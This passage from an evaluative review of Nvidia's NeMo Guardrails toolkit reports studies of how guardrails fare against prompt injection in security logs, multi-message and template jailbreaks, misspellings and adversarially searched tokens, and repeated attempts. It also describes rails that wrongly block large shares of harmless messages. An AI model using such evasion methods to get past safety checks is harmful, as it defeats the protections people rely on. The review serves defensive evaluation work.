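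IBM researchers DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a different complaint in *OneShield*, which presents their own guardrail system. They write that NeMo Guardrails' "reliance on predefined rules limits flexibility" and that the rules need continual updating. They also repeat the nearest-neighbour criticism in nearly the same words as Dong and colleagues.

NeMo Guardrails is more flexible than its critics suggest. When no flow covers a message, the LLM can generate the next step from the most similar flows, so the developer doesn't have to foresee every request. This gives the developer less control, and one who wants certainty about a subject still has to write a rule for it.

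The complaint is more convincing about maintenance. Nvidia recommends at least three examples per canonical form, so a bank with 77 kinds of query needs at least 231 examples, and someone has to revise them when the bank's products change. Nvidia's topic-control model reduces this work by accepting a written description of what the bot may discuss. IBM's system also needs upkeep. DeLuca and colleagues describe periodically updating each of its detectors with production data and some human help.

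### Red Hat's integration

Red Hat, which IBM owns, now distributes NeMo Guardrails. *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails*, part of Red Hat's documentation for version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform, describes a guardrail service based on IBM software. According to the newer *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the platform includes Nvidia's toolkit, and users don't need an Nvidia subscription. Red Hat also wrote a rail, added in version 0.23 of the toolkit, that lets developers use text classifiers from Hugging Face.

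Rob Geada of Red Hat tested that rail on his laptop. In Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), he first wrote a long list of suspicious phrases for the toolkit to look for, then replaced it with a small classifier from the security company Protect AI. He tried both on 13 prompts of his own. In Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026), he ran both on a much larger public collection of attacks and harmless prompts.

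| Check | Correct on 13 prompts | Accuracy on large collection | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of phrases | 5 | 51% | 17% | 3% |
| Classifier | 12 | 89% | 82% | 2% |

The small test was misleading about the list of phrases. Geada had picked four innocent questions likely to trigger it, including one about recovery mode on a laptop, and the list blocked all four. On the large collection, it blocked very few harmless prompts but missed five attacks in six. Geada calls its accuracy only marginally better than a coin flip. The published rates imply that about 57% of the prompts were attacks, so a filter that refused every message would have scored higher, at about 57%. Geada himself warns developers that a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score on a test made up entirely of dangerous prompts.

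The classifier was about three times slower, though still fast enough that few users would notice. Both checks ran in the same toolkit, so the gap between 51% and 89% comes entirely from which check the developer added. Neither figure measures Nvidia's own safety models. Red Hat isn't a disinterested tester, since it develops and supports the toolkit in partnership with Nvidia.

Red Hat's documentation also shows how easily a simple rule can block legitimate messages. The introductory configuration blocks any message containing the word "password", including one from a customer who has forgotten theirs, and it blocks users who give their names. These rules are demonstrations, but a developer who copied them into a bank's chatbot would soon get complaints from customers.

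Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, describes placing the rails in a proxy, a program that inspects requests passing through it, so that the developer doesn't have to change the agent's code. The example is a bank's customer-service agent that might otherwise explain cheque fraud or help someone bake a chocolate cake. Red Hat also offers rails for the calls that agents make to outside tools, but only as a preview, and it advises against using them in production.

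### Adoption and practitioners' reviews

The project's following has grown steadily. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects, counted 4,531 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) in March 2025. GitPedia counted 6,429 in June 2026, and *NeMo Guardrails Trial*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake that uses data from September, puts the figure at about 7,200. The software had been downloaded 5.3 million times by early December 2026, including nearly 1.5 million times in the last quarter and 479,164 in the previous 30 days, according to *nemoguardrails* on pepy.tech, which tracks Python downloads. The download counts include automated downloads, which a single company can generate every time it tests its software, so they don't show how many people use NeMo Guardrails.

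Adoption figures also don't show whether the rails work. A developer may download the toolkit and use it badly, or use it only to keep a bot on topic. Customer testimonials don't show it either. Nvidia quotes Anthony Goonetilleke, an executive at the telecoms software company Amdocs, calling technologies like NeMo Guardrails "essential", but the endorsement doesn't include a count of attacks stopped or customers wrongly refused. Adoption does show that companies find the toolkit practical enough to build on, which was far from clear in 2023.

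Reviews by consultancies are more informative, because their staff have used the toolkit on client projects or compared it with alternatives. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, rates tools in its regular Technology Radar. It moved NeMo Guardrails from "Assess" in April 2024 to "Trial" a year later and then, in November 2025, to "Adopt", its strongest recommendation. Its teams found the toolkit easy to use and liked being able to add it to existing applications without rewriting much code. They reported using it in applications ranging from simple chatbots to complex agents. The toolkit's absence from the current edition probably means little, because Thoughtworks doesn't re-review every earlier entry.

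Neither consultancy reports how long developers take to learn Colang, which Nvidia describes as simple and intuitive. Many developers may not need to learn it, because anyone who uses only the built-in checks can leave the Colang file empty. How hard it is to learn matters mainly to developers who want to script conversations, a feature that Nvidia believes no other guardrail toolkit offers.

Rubinlake is more cautious than Thoughtworks and recommends a trial. It considers the toolkit a good fit for applications that need defined conversation paths, but a weaker one for agents with powerful tools, where restricting permissions matters more than filtering text. It notes that recent versions can run LLM-based checks in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the cost. New versions also break existing code often enough that developers should plan to test each upgrade.

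The most serious concern about the toolkit is how it behaves when a check malfunctions. Before version 0.24.0, an error in a rail could let a streamed reply through, and the toolkit could treat an unreadable verdict from a content-safety model as approval. The output check in the 2023 paper had much the same flaw. Nvidia fixed the newer faults in August 2026, but many developers have been slow to upgrade. More than half of the downloads that pepy.tech counted over the last quarter were of versions older than 0.24.0.

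## Independent measurements, including resistance to jailbreaks

A useful test of a guardrail measures at least the share of harmful inputs it catches, the share of harmless inputs it blocks, and the delay it adds, because a good score on one means little without the others.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, uses the same three measures, which it calls security, utility and efficiency. It also separates attacks that get past the guardrail from attacks that draw a harmful answer, because the model may still refuse. The original Llama Guard, placed in front of Llama 3 8B, let through 70% of the jailbreaks, but only 23% drew a harmful answer. Without any guardrail the figure was 24%, so nearly all the protection came from the model. None of the nine guardrails tested did best on everything. GuardReasoner, which was best at preventing harmful answers,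 also used the most memory and added one of the longest delays.

NeMo Guardrails isn't one of the nine. Wang and colleagues only classify it, along with more than 40 other defences that include Nvidia's Aegis models and jailbreak detector, none of which they tested. Their classification of the toolkit as "dynamic" is debatable, because they use the term for guardrails that alter the input to neutralise an attack, and the toolkit's standard yes/no checks only allow or refuse a message.

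### A test on security logs

In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested the toolkit on an assistant for security analysts. Three of the four researchers work at Clone Systems, a company in Cyprus, and the fourth is at the University of Thessaly. The assistant reads alerts and log entries from an organisation's computers and recommends responses, such as blocking an internet address or stopping a program. Attackers write some of the text in those logs, so the assistant is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read.

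The team placed the toolkit between the assistant and its model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. An input rail used the model to check whether a log entry only described an attack or contained an attacker's instructions. An output rail checked for personal data and details of the organisation's network, and a small topical rail blocked requests unrelated to security.

The researchers then ran 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines through the toolkit. For comparison, they had the model alone label each input as an attack or not. They also tried two ways to cut the cost.

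| Set-up | Hostile inputs caught | Harmless inputs blocked | LLM calls per allowed message | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1 | 0.31 seconds |
| Toolkit | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3 | 14.14 seconds |

The toolkit caught every prompt that the team took from two public collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and placed in log entries without further disguise. It caught only 80% of those from a third, HarmBench. According to Koutidis and colleagues, the input rail classified the ten it missed as ambiguous. The toolkit also missed one of 50 inputs that the team had disguised.

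This is a big improvement, but the same model, Phi-4, made the decision in both cases. The input rail made all the detections, apparently because its prompt contained better instructions than the baseline prompt. A developer could probably get much of the benefit by using that prompt without the toolkit.

Koutidis and colleagues call the rails "default" and avoided tuning them to the test. However, they worded the input and output rails specifically for security logs, and the input prompt included an explicit warning about one kind of disguise that appears in the test. A developer who installs the toolkit and keeps its general-purpose prompts shouldn't expect the same recall.

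The hostile inputs also came from general collections of harmful requests, not from attacks written for security assistants. The test is therefore better evidence that the rail can spot a harmful request in a log entry than that it can stop an attacker from making the assistant block the wrong computer.

The 0.1% false positive rate represents a single log line, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Even a rate this low can matter when attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 were hostile, the toolkit would produce about one false alarm for every attack it caught.

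The 46-fold increase in the median delay exaggerates how much the toolkit slows an assistant. The model alone only had to give a short verdict, while the 14 seconds apparently include writing a full reply, which an unguarded assistant would also have to write. When the input rail blocked a message, it took only about half a second in total. The number of model calls is a fairer measure. Each allowed message takes three calls with the toolkit and one without it. Rebedea and colleagues estimated the same ratio in 2023, for a different set of three calls. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable when a person approves each action, but too long for something like checking a login.

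Neither of the team's attempts to reduce the delay worked well. The first was a simple text filter that caught all 50 disguised inputs without calling a model, but the team had built it to reverse the exact disguises in the test. It raised overall recall only to 95.0%. The median delay barely changed because most messages are harmless and still have to go through every check.

The second was a small LLM that decided which messages needed the full toolkit. It cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds but cut recall to 58.0%. Having the toolkit check the messages that the small model approved restored recall to 95.0%, but took an average of 3.64 calls per message, more than using the toolkit for everything.

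The team also ran a live exercise with 54 alerts, which led to 41 recommendations, 36 of them correct. One named the wrong target, and a separate program that checks each command would have rejected it. The other four called for blocking the attacker's address, when the expected response was to disable a compromised account. The assistant could choose only from a short list of actions, and a person had to approve each one. Those limits contained the mistakes, which supports the advice from ctsd and Rubinlake to restrict what an agent can do as well as filter what it reads and writes.

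### The toolkit against a plain LLM judge

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) compared the toolkit with a much simpler guardrail of their own, an LLM judge that uses a single prompt to label each message as harmless or as one of four kinds of harmful content. They ran both guardrails on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using single-message attacks and equivalent attacks spread over several messages. They counted a multi-message attack as blocked if the guardrail flagged any of its messages.

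| Guardrail and model | Single-message attacks missed | Multi-message attacks missed | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmless conversations with toxic words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit, GPT-3.5 | 50.0% | 45.5% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Judge, GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| Toolkit, GPT-4 | 51.8% | 0% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 14.1% | 0% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

With GPT-3.5, neither guardrail was clearly better. The judge missed far fewer attacks, but it blocked about three-quarters of the harmless conversations that contained toxic words, while the toolkit allowed nearly all of them. With GPT-4, the judge did at least as well as the toolkit on every measure.

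With GPT-4, the toolkit blocked every multi-message attack, but it also blocked almost all the harmless conversations, so the perfect score means little. The wording of the check is probably part of the reason. The prompt that Broomfield and colleagues print forbids "garbled language", and they had put the harmless conversations into the same unusual format as the attacks. GPT-4, as the stronger model, may have applied that rule more faithfully. It didn't improve results against single-message attacks, about half of which the toolkit still missed.

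By default, the toolkit checks each message on its own. When the researchers included earlier messages, the share of attacks it missed with GPT-3.5 rose from 45.5% to 62.2%, even though the added context should make it easier to piece an attack together. Broomfield and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody has optimised the toolkit for attacks of this kind. But including earlier messages also raised the judge's misses, from 5.2% to 17.5%, so GPT-3.5 itself was probably much of the problem.

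The team also tested the toolkit on GPT-4o with a set of attacks that included images. The toolkit cut the attacks' success rate from 44% to 7% but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 13% to 42%. That refusal rate is much better than blocking 96% of harmless conversations, but few companies would accept it in a customer-service bot.

These tests cover only the yes/no input check, so they don't measure how well topical rails work. The researchers also designed the judge themselves, and all three models are now old.

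### Nvidia's safety models under attack

Developers can replace the yes/no prompts with Nvidia's trained safety models, including its jailbreak detector. In a 2025 test of six detectors, Nvidia's caught 87% of 78 known jailbreaks but missed most of them after the researchers altered them.

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. These included the defensive and permissive versions of Llama Guard that Nvidia trained in 2024, but not NeMo Guardrails. They started with 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, then altered the text and measured how the models' verdicts changed.

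The defensive version caught all the unsafe prompts in their original form, and the permissive version missed six. When the researchers picked the most effective minor misspelling for each prompt, the two versions missed 24% and 39%. The researchers also used a search algorithm to find extra tokens (words or parts of words) that would mislead each model. With one added token, the defensive version missed 15% of the unsafe prompts and the permissive version missed 26%. Both did better than the 44.5% average for all 15 models, but with four added tokens they missed 81% and 96%. The search needs access to a model's internal workings, which is easy to get when the developer publishes the model.

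The defensive version resists jailbreaks partly by blocking too much. It missed almost none of the unsafe requests that the researchers placed inside published jailbreak templates, but it also blocked 52% of the safe requests in the same templates, compared with 18% for the permissive version. How much these false alarms matter is debatable, because few people would put an innocent question inside a jailbreak.

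Bassani and Sanchez didn't test whether an LLM would have answered the prompts that got through. They used only English prompts. They warn that a good score on 100 obvious cases doesn't show that a model is robust in general. The study doesn't cover several safety models that Nvidia has released since.

### Repeated attempts

Koutidis et al. and Broomfield et al. tested the toolkit with fixed sets of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon et al. (2026) show how repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

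On the security logs, the toolkit missed 5.5% of hostile inputs. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting an input past it within 13 attempts. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. Repeating a message that the rail detects may never work, but an attacker could succeed much sooner by learning which requests are hard for it to classify.

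In the Commission's results, Nvidia's permissive model missed only 5% of the combinations of 100 unsafe requests and 84 jailbreak templates, but each request got past it with at least one template. With the defensive model, no template worked for 94 of the requests.

Attackers can also use each reply to plan their next message. Wang and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open rival to Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 model, against two attacks that unfold over several messages. One followed a fixed script, and WildGuard reduced its success rate from 23% to 15%. The other adapted as it went along, and succeeded 91% of the time without WildGuard and 96% with it. But WildGuard reduced the success rate of another adaptive attack, which used single messages, from 49% to zero.

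### What counts as a success

The definition of a successful jailbreak can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on three small models without guardrails and judged the responses in several ways. One kind of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when an LLM judged whether the response was specific and convincing. Many of the responses that passed the first test had only restated the request.

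Nguyen and colleagues also put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each. Every request succeeded at least once according to the refusal-phrase method, but only half did according to the LLM judge. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. The LLM judge looks much more sensible, but the researchers had not independently validated it, and they tested only 50 requests.

Studies of NeMo Guardrails also differ in what they count as a block. The 2023 moderation results included the model's own refusals, while Koutidis and colleagues counted what the input rail caught. Broomfield and colleagues counted a whole conversation as flagged if any message in it was flagged, which makes both successful blocks and false alarms more likely as conversations get longer.

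Configuration matters at least as much. The same kind of yes/no check blocked 0.1% of harmless inputs in one study and 96% in another. The first study used a prompt adapted to security logs and tested it on routine log lines, while the second tested a general policy on deliberately strange conversations. The studies also used different models. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a bank's chatbot would block customers' harmless messages.

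*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with Nvidia, notes that there is "no common standard" for evaluating safety models.
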